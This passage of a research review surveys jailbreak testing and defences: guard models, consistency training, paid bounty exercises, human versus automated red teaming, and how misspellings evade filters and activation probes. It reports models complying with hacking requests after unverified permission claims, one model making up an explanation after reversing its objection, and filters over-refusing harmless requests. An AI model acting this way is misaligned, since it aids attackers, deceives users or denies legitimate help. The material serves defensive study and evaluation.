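Qwen3Guard's fall is real, but Llama Guard's apparent loss of 26 points mostly disappears, because it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. Granite-Guardian was steady, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and wrongly refused 25.7% of the harmless ones.

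Young suspects that some guard models had seen the public prompts, or many like them, during training, but the study cannot prove it. The new prompts were also of a different kind, since Young wrote them to be hard to detect, and there were so few that the results have a margin of error of about eight points either way. The comparison is strong evidence that success on known prompts can be a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar ones. It does not show that repairing a cause would have helped, because none of the ten models had been repaired in this way.

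Two training methods come closer to testing that. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, had a model respond to a plain harmful request, then trained it to give the same response when the request was disguised. This made Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to jailbreaks. A variant that trained the model to match its internal activations instead of its responses helped less. The method doesn't require anyone to write example refusals but, like the rewriting defence that Broomfield and colleagues tested, it cannot help where the model already complies with the plain request.

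*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes such training on 100 harmful requests paired with jailbroken versions, followed by a test on 100 different requests in the same format. Because the test uses the same format, it can show whether a repair carries over to new requests but not whether it carries over to new ways of disguising them, which is what a developer most needs to know about a general weakness.

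Chua and colleagues aimed at the gap between recognising harm and refusing. For each harmful training prompt, their method adds a penalty of

max(0, m − harmfulness signal) + max(0, m − refusal signal)

where m is a minimum strength for both signals. The penalty disappears only when both are strong enough. Similar terms keep both signals low on harmless prompts, and further terms apply the same rule while the model is writing its answer, because the harmfulness signal often returns at that stage even after a jailbreak has suppressed it in the prompt. Across four jailbreaks, the average success rate fell to less than a quarter of its previous level on both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The repaired models also refused fewer harmless requests than the originals. This is the best support for repairing causes, although the tests used standard jailbreaks and leave open how the repair would fare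 against one designed to defeat it.

### Filters that learn to reject the form

A filter trained on thousands of misspelled harmful requests may reject harmless misspelled requests too. The attack success rate would fall, and anyone who tested only harmful prompts would think the repair had worked. Claude v1.3 had a fault of this kind, refusing harmful requests in role-play form but also a harmless request that Wei and colleagues put in the same form.

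In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) shows how easily filters learn such shortcuts. He trained probes on 18 collections containing 105,000 harmful and harmless prompts. In many collections, every prompt had the same label, so a probe could do well by learning what each collection looked like. For example, if all the emails in the training data are harmless, a probe can learn to treat the email format as a sign that a prompt is safe.

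To measure the effect, Fomin left each collection out of the training data in turn and tested the probe on it. He calculated the probability that the probe scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. For Llama 3.1 8B, this was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts and 0.912 when they came from a collection left out. Depending on the model, 28% to 44% of the features that mattered most to the probes were shortcuts specific to particular collections. Standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight in training, did not close the gap.

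This gives reason to doubt that a large and varied set of examples will by itself teach a filter the cause of a failure. It also strengthens the case for testing by feature, since a filter that reacts mainly to format can still score high on a mixed benchmark.

Training a model to refuse more can also make it refuse harmless requests. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), Llama 3.1 70B became the safest of the models tested, but after training on nearly 4,000 examples it refused more than 20% of requests that only looked harmful. The other models' refusal rates on such requests stayed fairly stable. The expert who used *NeuroBreak* also found that a strengthened model rejected substantially more harmless requests.

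Such overreaction isn't inevitable. The repair in *HARC* reduced needless refusals, and the best filter in *Rapid Response* raised them only slightly. Peng and colleagues admit that the *Rapid Response* result may be too favorable, because they took the harmless conversations for both training and testing from the same public collection.

The harm done by a filter that rejects every request in a particular form depends on how common that form is in normal use. Few people send ordinary questions in Base64, so rejecting all of it would inconvenience hardly anyone, but misspellings, lists and long documents are common. Developers who repair a weakness to one of these common forms therefore need harmless examples that share it. Training on text with added typos and matching safety data for style are both based on this idea. Testers also need to send harmless requests with the feature as well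 as harmful ones. If a filter does better on disguised requests than on plain ones, as Google DeepMind's selected probe did, it may be reacting to the disguise.

### Reuse, severity and what attackers really do

Simple arithmetic helps in judging the claim that general weaknesses do more harm. If N people try a weakness, each succeeds with probability p, and each success does harm h, the expected harm is N × p × h. A weakness explainable in one sentence has a large N, because people can apply it to their own requests without understanding why it works. A failure that depends on one exact prompt and one request usually has a small N.

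But h can vary far more than N. Ten thousand insulting jokes do less damage than one usable answer about a dangerous pathogen. Peng and colleagues' approach lets some jailbreaks succeed and then blocks the rest of the class. They concede that this may be inadequate where a single answer can directly cause great harm. They expect it to work better where misuse takes a long series of exchanges, because the developer then has time to respond.

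Evidence about real attackers raises a different doubt. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, an analysis of prompt logs and other files from people who used AI for hacking and fraud. The files came from machines running coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had accidentally exposed the files online and mostly used closed commercial models.

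Cisco Talos found that, most of the time, the user simply claimed to have permission and the model complied. Some users said they owned the equipment, and others called the work a security competition or a "bug bounty", a scheme in which companies pay people to report flaws. This happened across models and platforms, and Cisco Talos found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate tricks. A tester might reasonably ask why anyone should study misspellings when attackers can get what they want by claiming permission.

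The logs also contain more complicated cases. Some users split a harmful project into small tasks across several sessions, so that no single request looked dangerous. In other conversations, the models objected and asked for proof of authorisation. When one model kept refusing, its user switched to another without safeguards, which did the work. Another user, who understood little about programming, got a model to build a tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model objected repeatedly, but only after it had delivered the basic tool.

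Attackers' skill mattered a great deal even when the guardrails failed. Novices produced crude tools that they struggled to repair or improve, while experienced attackers built sophisticated systems. This counts against the simplest version of the argument from reuse, which holds that a jailbreak anyone can copy gives everyone the same power. In hacking, at least, most of the harm from an easily exploited weakness may come from people who were already skilled.

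The logs cannot show how common any of this is. People who leave their files exposed are probably less careful than other attackers, and logs from coding tools contain little about biology or chemistry. Cisco Talos gives no success rate for claims of permission. It also did not send the same requests without the claims, so some of the models might have complied anyway.

One case comes close to a paired test. A user asked for help sending mass email to old address lists, and the model objected that the recipients had never signed up and that the messages were close to phishing. The user then claimed that the addresses came from his former customers. The model reversed its judgement and made up an explanation for file names that contradicted the claim. The two requests differed mainly by one unverified sentence, although it came well into the conversation.

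If such claims work widely, they are themselves a general weakness, so the logs are no objection to looking for general weaknesses. They do give testers a good reason to look at what attackers use before choosing which features to study, since testers might otherwise choose the wrong ones.

A claim of permission, however, is harder to fix than a misspelling because it changes what a reasonable answer would be. A security professional with permission to test a company's servers should get help that an intruder should not. Training a model to always ignore or always trust the claim would make it treat the two alike. The more likely remedy is some proof of permission from outside the prompt. Task splitting poses a different problem because it happens across a series of requests, so it can't be found by testing single prompts.

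### Severe failures that may never recur

The argument for seeking general weaknesses is about how to spend testing time. It doesn't justify leaving a severe failure unrepaired just because nobody has reproduced it. Once someone has obtained a dangerous answer, they can share the text with people who then need no jailbreak. An answer obtained through one lucky sample can therefore spread as widely as one obtained through a general weakness.

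A developer who learns of a severe failure can block the exact prompt at once and then test whether other prompts cause the same failure. Blocking the prompt takes little work and may stop people who copy it, while the slower test shows whether a larger repair is necessary. Severity should also affect which general weaknesses developers address first. A prompt feature that makes a model slightly more likely to help with a weapon may deserve attention before one that makes it much more likely to write insults.

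## How human testers find weaknesses, and how they compare with automated search

Testers often discover a general weakness through one surprising answer. Suppose a bookshop's chatbot has instructions never to reveal how a novel ends. It refuses when a tester asks for the ending of a particular novel, but reveals it when the tester asks again in a long, chatty message about a train journey.

The cause could be the length of the message, its friendly tone, the train journey or luck. The tester repeats the message to rule out luck, then changes one thing at a time, sending a long message with no small talk and a short one with plenty of it. If only the long messages work, the tester tries long messages about other novels and compares them with the plain question. The tester can then propose that long messages weaken this chatbot's refusals, a claim that other people can check.

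People readily probe a model, notice odd behavior and guess at the cause, but fewer then vary the suspected feature and try it on other requests.

### What testers do and why

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who tried to make language models misbehave. They held the interviews in December 2022 and January 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. The group included professional testers, academics, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. The researchers first approached the people who posted most about jailbreaks online, so the sample represents enthusiasts better than ordinary users or criminals.

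Most of the interviewees looked for weaknesses out of curiosity or for fun, though many also worried about harm and some did it for a living. One described falling into "a trance state of trial and error" for an hour or two. They reworded requests with synonyms, asked for the same answer again, and started new conversations so earlier messages would not affect the result. Some wrote the model's hidden instructions themselves so they could tell whether the model had broken them.

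One interviewee worked more systematically, listing ten or twenty approaches along one side of a grid and groups of people, such as those defined by race, gender or age, along the other, then trying every combination. The results can help show whether the approach or the topic is causing failures. If one approach gets past the model's guardrails for every group, the weakness is probably to that approach, but if one group causes trouble under every approach, the problem is probably the topic.

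Such discipline was rare. Apart from the professionals, most interviewees spent between fifteen minutes and an afternoon on an attack. Most kept no structured records of their prompts or the answers, although many thought they should. A tester without records can remember a striking success but can't say how many similar prompts failed. One interviewee complained about people who regenerated the answer to a single prompt many times, got 12 toxic answers out of 100, and called the model 12% toxic, although the figure described only that prompt.

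Inie and colleagues sorted the methods their interviewees described into 12 strategies and 35 narrower techniques, and observed that techniques often go out of date sooner than strategies. For example, a developer may block a particular role-play prompt within days, while role play keeps working in new forms. This somewhat supports studying features instead of collecting prompts, although the evidence comes from interviews and the researchers did not measure how long each technique lasted.

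Professional teams also have to work out whether one answer is part of a pattern. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's team, which had carried out more than 80 operations by October 2024. The team starts from the harm a product could do and works backwards to the ways someone might cause it. It also considers what the model can understand, because testing a small model with an encoding it can't read would probably waste time.

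Simple handmade techniques often worked as well as computer-optimised attacks, and sometimes better. The optimised attacks usually need full access to the model's internals, which most commercial products don't offer. In one operation, the team tried a range of techniques on a model that accepts text and images. The model usually refused illegal requests typed as text but often complied when the instructions appeared in an image. Finding this general weakness in how the model handles images is much more useful to a developer than finding a single bad answer.

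Bullwinkel and colleagues note that after a single bad answer, testers may not know how likely the same prompt, or a similar one, is to succeed again. Testers also have little insight into why it worked or what else might work. Microsoft built a free tool called PyRIT partly for this reason. It produces variations of a prompt, sends them and scores the answers, so testers can test more widely and estimate how often a failure occurs.

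The team still relies on people to decide which harms matter and to judge difficult answers, and it has consulted specialists on subjects such as medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. When it tested an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times, and people labelled the results.

### Counting failures per person per hour

Meta's testing of Llama 2 in 2023 is an early example of large-scale human testing. More than 350 people took part, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, law and creative writing. Their attacks included hypothetical questions, malformed or misspelled inputs, and long dialogues. After each dialogue, the tester recorded the area of risk and rated its severity on a five-point scale.

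Meta measured a model's robustness by the number of prompts that produced a violating answer, per person per hour:

γ = violating prompts found / (testers × hours)

For the 7-billion-parameter version, the number of violating prompts a tester found per hour (γ) fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of testing and retraining. Testers found one about every 33 minutes at first and about every two and a quarter hours by the end.

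This measure shows how much human time it takes to find a failure, which the attack success rate leaves out. Someone who sends a hundred careless prompts an hour and someone who sends five careful ones may find the same number of failures, despite very different success rates. The time matters because attackers also have limited patience.

But γ depends on the testers as well as the model. It rises as they gain experience and falls if less skilled people replace them. It also counts prompts rather than weaknesses, so a tester who finds one weakness and uses it in ten prompts scores higher than one who finds three unrelated weaknesses and stops. And because the rate combines every type of attack, it can't show whether misspellings or long dialogues contributed anything.

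Testers reported that requests for creative writing, or for odd specific details, usually got past the refusals of early versions of Meta's model, and that positive language often hid a harmful request. They also noticed that one intermediate version called some content inappropriate and then provided it anyway. Meta analysed the dialogues after each exercise and used them in further safety training, and later versions no longer provided content after calling it inappropriate.

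Meta also tested each new candidate model on the prompts that had worked in earlier exercises. On average, the new model rejected 90% of them. Because Meta had trained on data from these exercises, this shows that it had fixed most of the known failures, but is weak evidence that the model would reject new prompts that use the same features.

### Paying people to find universal jailbreaks

Testers in later exercises had a narrower goal and could earn money by reaching it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested an early version of Anthropic's input and output filters. They invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, to find one jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the model answered.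 An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as a typical answer from a model without safeguards.

The published figure of "over 3,000 hours" is cautious. The researchers' central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They inferred the time from usage logs and adjusted it using the testers' reports, which may have been too high.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine reports answered more than six at the half-score standard. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five, and the most successful tester answered six across all their reports. Four reports answered the hardest question and more than 30 answered the easiest, so a different choice of questions could have changed the result considerably.

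The filters resisted these attacks, but they would also have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which no commercial service could accept. Sharma and colleagues later built filters that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, but the paid testers never attacked that version.

Many of the best reports scored well because of how the answers were graded. The automatic judge compared each answer with a list of expected facts. Some testers replaced a harmful question with an innocent-sounding paraphrase, and others got the model to write extremely long answers, which earned points simply because they were so long. The researchers believe that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's answers would have been.

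A prompt feature that makes answers longer, such as a request for a list or a long output, may raise the measured attack success rate even if it has no effect on the guardrail.

Sharma and colleagues also sent a random tenth of the testers' prompts to several versions of the system. A model with no safety training gave a successful answer to only about 16% of them, probably because the testers had changed the questions so much to get past the filters. Safety training reduced the success rate to 14%, an input filter to 2%, and both filters together to 0.5%. Because most of the prompts would have failed without any safeguards, dividing successes by attempts would have exaggerated how much the safeguards blocked.

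One reported weakness seemed universal at first. The cause was a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens to the user after the output filter had flagged an answer. A test of the filter alone would have missed this fault.

Cunningham and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 on four successive designs, using eight questions instead of ten. A finding was "high-risk" if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight, and a universal jailbreak had to get answers to all of them.

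| Design | Attempts | High-risk findings | Universal jailbreaks found by paid testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One filter that reads prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Small filter that passes suspicious cases to a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Probe that passes suspicious cases to a filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The first row shows that a test that finds no jailbreak can prove little. In the 2025 exercise, paid testers found no universal jailbreak against separate filters. Against a later version of the same design, set to refuse far fewer harmless requests, they found four, after a self-reported average of 27 hours each.

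The third row has a similar caveat. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks against that design, with substantial effort and the help of automated tools. The zero in the table therefore reflects only what the bounty participants found under that programme's incentives.

The final design had the lowest rate of high-risk findings, after an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, but it may not have been the strongest. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four findings on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The researchers also changed the questions and the payments partway through the series.

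### From conversations to named categories

Paid contests show how hard it is to break a system, but their reports don't automatically show which features made the attacks succeed. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2026), Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues at Sapienza University in Rome tried to identify those features from attacks by 48 master's students. Each student had two hours to attack Minerva, a small model trained on Italian and English. Their nine tasks ranged from eliciting biased or harmful answers to extracting a secret word. They produced 1,364 conversations, 185 of them successful.

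The researchers compared these conversations with earlier classifications and grouped the techniques into seven families. They labelled every conversation by hand, often with more than one family. They also marked conversations in which the student used no technique, which provide a rough baseline.

| Family | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made triggers found by computer search (outside the seven families) | 51 | 23.5% |
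| Corrupting the conversation's context | 198 | 17.2% |
| Role play and fiction | 696 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 14.4% |
| Overload, including very long prompts | 289 | 13.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 11.9% |
| Claimed privileges | 100 | 11.0% |
| Obfuscation, including misspelling | 139 | 9.4% |
| No technique | 110 | 6.4% |

The techniques students used most often were not necessarily the most successful. Students used role play and fiction in half of their conversations, but corrupting the context worked slightly more often. Obfuscation was the least successful of the seven families of techniques, working in 13 of 139 conversations. Students who used no technique succeeded in 7 of 110 conversations, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

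We can't tell from these rates how much each feature weakens the model, because the students chose which technique to use on which task. One task, breaking an arbitrary rule in the model's instructions, had a success rate of 48%, so any family of techniques that students often used there would look stronger than it was. The obfuscation family also includes encodings and rare languages, which a small model may fail to understand, so its low rate is weak evidence about misspelling in particular.

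The taxonomy did help with defence. Giarrusso and colleagues gave GPT-5 the user's side of 91 successful attacks and asked whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. GPT-5 recognised 65.9% of the attacks without the taxonomy and 78.0% with it. With the taxonomy, it caught 13 attacks that it had missed without it, but missed two that it had previously caught. Every conversation in the test was an attack, so the taxonomy might also have caused more false alarms on innocent conversations.

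### People against machines

An early comparison made automated testing look badly inadequate. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared experienced testers with six automated attacks on four defences, all built on the small model Llama 3 8B, using 240 harmful requests. Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request, and up to three testers could try the same one. Human reviewers and a language model then checked the successes.

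| Defence | Human testers | Six automated attacks combined |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0.0%, from the defence's original paper |

Human testers succeeded on more than 70% of requests against three of the defences. But DERTA had already failed on 68.3% of requests under the combined automated attacks, and the zero for CYGNET comes from a separate set of tests, so RR and LAT give the clearest evidence of a large gap between human testers and automated attacks.

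People could hold a conversation, while every automated attack had to succeed with a single message, so the experiment doesn't show that human ingenuity caused the gap. About 92% of the successful human attacks on these requests took more than one message. Some of the automated attacks had a different advantage, because they could read the model's internal numbers. Li and colleagues warn against treating the results as a direct comparison, and add that human testing costs orders of magnitude more.

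Using several messages may not explain the difference either. When Broomfield and colleagues spread fixed content over several messages, the average success rate rose by only about three percentage points. A human tester can read each reply and adapt the next message, which may matter more than the number of messages. This is only a reasonable guess, because the two studies used different models and attacks.

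Li and colleagues released 2,912 prompts from 537 successful conversations, along with each tester's main tactic and comments, but withheld the models' answers. Several tactics worked against all four defences, including obfuscation, a series of harmless-looking steps, and direct requests. The success of direct requests suggests that the defences had some gaps that testers could exploit without disguising what they wanted.

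Timm and colleagues made a more controlled comparison in their July 2026 leaderboard paper for FAR.AI. They broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random. One experienced tester assembled another 500, leaving out blocks that rarely worked and favouring those that had worked well. The team ran both sets through the same tests and counted a combination as universal if it passed their threshold in at least one of five areas of risk.

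| Model | Random: universal out of 1,000 | Expert: universal out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert tried half as many combinations as the random search, so the raw counts understate the expert's advantage. On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini, the shares were 46.2% and 1.8%. The expert's successes also carried over more often to three or more areas of risk. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, had no universal failures under either method.

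But the expert and the program found mostly the same weak areas. For each method, the researchers ranked the ten combinations of model (Grok or Gemini) and risk area by how often attacks succeeded. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean identical order. They conclude that the expert improved attacks on weaknesses that random search already exposes, rather than uncovering different ones.

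That conclusion goes slightly beyond the evidence. Both methods drew on the same 67 building blocks, so the expert could not invent a new kind of attack. Part of the correlation may also come from Grok being weaker than Gemini overall. Finally, the ranking compares areas of risk, not features of prompts, so the correlation would be just as high if the two methods had succeeded in chemistry for entirely different reasons.

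The result is still useful to a developer deciding where to look first. Given FAR.AI's tools, random search found a universal jailbreak for about $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini, and it pointed to the same areas as the expert. Much of the expert's advantage came from knowing which building blocks to leave out. The random trials measured each block's contribution, so a second automated round could probably use those measurements to recover some of that advantage.

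Random selection is also a weak form of automation. Timm and colleagues excluded programs that revise a prompt after seeing the model's response, because running them across so many combinations would have cost too much. They note that such programs can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The zeros for Claude and GPT therefore apply only to fixed attacks, and the comparison does not show whether an expert would beat a program that revises its prompts.

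Automated tools did well in two of the human exercises. The ready-made triggers in the Sapienza challenge had the highest success rate of any category, though students used them in only 51 conversations. At Anthropic, experts using automated tools broke a design that had withstood universal attacks from the paid testers. In both cases a person chose the target and a program supplied or refined the attack, so neither result shows how well people or programs do alone.

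Programs are clearly better at repetition. They can send a prompt hundreds of times, keep complete records and run the plain version alongside it, which most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed did not do. People have been better at following up odd replies and noticing when a high score is meaningless. People are no longer the only ones who can guess what several failures have in common, since Tong and colleagues had a language model do this for CLIP's errors in 2023. For general weaknesses, it probably makes most sense for people to propose and question the features while programs test them on many requests.

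### Is red teaming "security theater"?

Some researchers doubt that red-teaming exercises deserve the weight that companies and governments give them. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six exercises on systems including GPT-4, Bing Chat and early versions of Claude, and surveyed the research literature. They found no agreement on what red teaming is for, who should do it, what counts as success or what to publish. A 2023 US executive order mentioned red teaming eight times but left most of these questions open.

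They argue that treating red teaming as an answer to every concern about safety "verges on security theater", meaning a display that reassures people without protecting them much. They still accept that red teaming can be valuable, and that companies may use it effectively in private alongside other methods.

They found that some testers, when short of time, kept returning to the same area of risk because harmful answers were easy to get there. This can produce many failures with one cause, while harder areas go untested. Meta's count of violating prompts per hour would reward this behaviour.

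Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise. One is whether the aim is to illustrate a handful of vulnerabilities, find a broad range of them or assess one specific risk. Their example of a vulnerability to illustrate is that spelling errors in a prompt might lead to unpredictable behaviour. An exercise with that aim could show that misspelling sometimes matters, but measuring how much it matters would take a different design.

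Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this scepticism and reply to some of it. They propose a standard description of each finding that covers the system, the potential attacker, the technique, the underlying weakness and the resulting harm. They also distinguish red teaming, which can uncover new kinds of harm, from benchmarks, which compare models on a fixed set of questions. Their stated goal is to raise the cost of an attack through repeated rounds of testing and repair, ideally well above what the attacker stands to gain, and they don't promise that testing will make a system safe.

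This answers the complaint about vague purposes better than the complaint about disclosure. Descriptions of findings are of limited use to outsiders if the company decides which findings to publish. Organisers released specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, and released the full set of attacks, 38,961 in all, in only one.

The exercises at Anthropic and FAR.AI meet more of the critics' demands. Their reports give the number of attempts or combinations, the standard for success and the main limitations, and Sharma and colleagues disclosed that testers had exploited their grading. But Anthropic was testing its own product with questions it chose. FAR.AI is independent of the developers it tested, but it withheld details of the successful jailbreaks from the public because those details could help attackers. Governments,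 AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can ask for the full version of the report.

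## Misspellings and other typing errors

Suppose a filter has to flag every message about umbrellas. It easily catches "umbrella", a common word that is probably a single token. If someone types "umbrlela", the tokenizer will probably split the word into several tokens. A small filter's training data may never have contained those tokens together, so the filter may not recognize the word. The larger model behind the filter was trained on far more misspelled text, and it can also use the surrounding words. Few words other than "umbrella" would fit in "it's raining, so take your umbrlela", so the model will probably answer as if the word were spelled correctly.

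The weakness comes from this difference in ability, which is a case of mismatched generalisation between a filter and the model it protects. It doesn't grow steadily with the number of errors. A few errors may defeat the filter while the model still understands the message, but if there are so many that the model can't understand it either, the user gets a confused but harmless reply.

Encoded text shows this lower limit clearly, as Wei and colleagues found with Base64. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on harmful requests in four other encodings. Seven of the models gave fewer harmful answers than usual in every encoding, while GPT-4o gave more in two and fewer in the other two. Ordinary misspelling rarely reaches this limit because it leaves most of the letters in place.

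### Misspelled insults and early filters

Testers found this weakness in filters for online comments years before chatbots became popular. In 2017 Google and its sister company Jigsaw released Perspective, a program that scores how toxic a comment is. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took nine insulting sentences from Perspective's website, where they scored between 79% and 91%. Small changes to the spelling or punctuation of the insulting words lowered the scores to between 2% and 20%. For example, swapping two letters in "stupid" lowered the score of "It's stupid and wrong" from 89% to 17%.

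A misspelling that lowered one sentence's score was likely to lower the scores of others, so the weakness was not tied to one exact text. Perspective also gave high scores, between 65% and 84%, to negated versions of the sentences, such as "It's not stupid and wrong". Its scores apparently depended more on particular words than on what the sentence meant, which would explain why misspelling those words had such a large effect.

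The nine examples don't measure how often a typo works, because the researchers tried different changes until the score fell. They also observed that Perspective was somewhat robust to random changes in toxic words.

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) measured how often classifiers catch hateful messages with unusual spelling. Its 3,728 short test messages are sorted into 29 tests, five of which cover such spelling. Perspective caught 98.6% of messages that plainly expressed hatred of a group, but 88.7% of hateful messages with two neighbouring letters swapped, 74.3% with a letter missing and 68.2% with digits in place of letters. One of two classifiers built on BERT, an earlier and smaller language model, caught 88.6% of the plain messages but only 43.9% of hateful messages with spaces inside words.

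These comparisons are approximate, because the spelling tests used different sentences from the plain test. Another commercial filter, SiftNinja, caught 7.9% of the plain messages and 11.3% of those with swapped letters. It missed nearly everything in both tests, so the higher figure doesn't mean it was good at reading misspellings. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result on one of their tests shows only that a filter lacks that particular weakness.

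Jigsaw later changed how Perspective reads text. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) explain that a fixed vocabulary of tokens makes a filter vulnerable to misspellings. Their replacement reads bytes, the small units in which computers store characters. At each position it scores blocks of one to four bytes and combines them according to those scores, so a wrong letter changes only a few blocks. The standard version has only about 102 million parameters, yet it matched or outperformed strong rivals in tests that included deliberately obscured text, so a filter can get better at reading misspellings without becoming much larger.

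### How far a typo reaches inside a model

David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), who work at the security company Zenity, found in *Latent Undertow* that ordinary typing errors can make a probe fail. This can happen even though the probe reads the protected model's activations, where the information should be available if the model understands the misspelled message. The study covered three open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B.

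Researchers took 100 harmless prompts and replaced single letters with their neighbours on the keyboard. At the misspelled token, the direction of the model's activations changed by 43 to 56 degrees on average, depending on the model and the layer, while their overall size hardly changed. Zero degrees means no change in direction, and 90 degrees means the old and new directions have nothing in common. The researchers used only typos that left the number of tokens unchanged, so replacing one familiar token with an unfamiliar one was enough to cause the change, without splitting the word into more pieces.

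Geometry gives a limit on what such a turn can do to a linear probe. If the activations form a vector (a list of numbers treated as an arrow) of length R, turning it by an angle θ moves its tip by

distance = 2R × sin(θ / 2)

The distance is 0.73R at 43 degrees and 0.94R at 56 degrees. Before the probe's score is converted to a number between 0 and 1, it can change by at most this distance multiplied by the length of the probe's weight vector. The real change is usually smaller, because much of the movement may be in directions that don't affect the score.

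In Llama, the disturbance had faded to below 15% of its original size about ten tokens after the typo, and it also faded rapidly in the other two models. A typo's effect on a probe therefore depends greatly on how close the typo is to the position the probe reads.

Many probes read activations only at the last token of the user's message. In Llama, a typo ten tokens earlier turned those activations by 4.7 degrees. Changing a question mark at the end to a full stop turned them by 7.9 degrees, and changing it to a slash turned them by 26.4 degrees, about three-quarters of the average difference between two different prompts (34.6 degrees).

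Typing errors changed Llama's answers much less than its activations. When the researchers asked it for the capital of "Crance", the activations at the end of the message turned by 44.2 degrees, but Llama replied that the user probably meant France and that the capital was Paris. In a larger comparison covering all three models, a language model judged that the models had understood the user's intention in the same way in 94.6% of cases.

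### Clustered and scattered errors

David and colleagues then measured how much this harms a probe. They trained a linear probe on 168,440 prompts from 29 public collections to detect malicious messages using Llama's activations at the last token. For the test, they added a cluster of ordinary typing errors to each message, mostly near the end. These were letters from neighbouring keys, stray capitals, and wrong or missing punctuation marks, and they changed about three characters per message on average.

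At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe detected 97.4% of the malicious messages without added errors and 85.4% of those with added errors. It therefore missed 2.6% of the messages without added errors and 14.6% of those with them, a miss rate more than five times as high.

A looser threshold recovers most of this loss. At a false positive rate of 5%, the probe would miss 33 of the 1,000 misspelled messages, still slightly more than the original 26. But it would also wrongly flag 50 of every 1,000 harmless messages instead of 10.

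The researchers next tried a more complex classifier at the same last token. It lost 12.5 percentage points, about as much as the simple one, so the problem came from reading at that token. Probes that read many tokens did much better when the errors were clustered. To test them on scattered errors, David and colleagues put a neighbouring-key typo in every second word, far more than most people would make.

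| What the probe reads | Detection lost, clustered errors | Detection lost, scattered errors |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | 12.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Average over the whole message | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Whole message, weighted by learned importance | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Whole message, strongest signals only | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Averaging over the whole message gave the best result for clustered errors and by far the worst for scattered ones. A few disturbed tokens hardly affect the average of a long message, but errors in every second word disturb many of the tokens being averaged. The two designs in the bottom rows can give more weight to tokens that still carry a clear signal. They lost the least under scattered errors, but their small lead over the 16-token average could be chance, given how much their results varied between test runs.

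A developer who tested only clustered errors might choose the whole-message average and believe that typos barely affected the probe. This is a good reason to vary both the number and the position of errors.

### Repairs and what they leave

Changing the probe's design nearly removes the loss from clustered errors, but scattered errors still cause a loss of almost four points. Developers would also have to replace the probe they already use, so David and colleagues tried two ways of repairing the last-token probe.

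They first retrained the probe on messages with random combinations of typing errors. It then detected 93.8% of malicious misspelled messages, up from 85.4%, and did no worse on correctly typed ones. Out of 1,000 malicious misspelled messages, it would miss about 62 instead of 146. That is still more than twice as many as it would miss without the errors, even though the training had included most of the kinds of error in the test.

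The other repair relies on the disturbance fading after a typo. The system adds about 30 tokens of fixed, neutral text after the user's message, and the probe reads at the end of this text, well away from any typo. The system then discards the added text so that it doesn't affect the answer. The probe detected 98.7% of the messages with clustered errors and 99.3% of those without. The extra text added less than four milliseconds when the system handled a single request, and 71 to 135 milliseconds when it handled 32 together.

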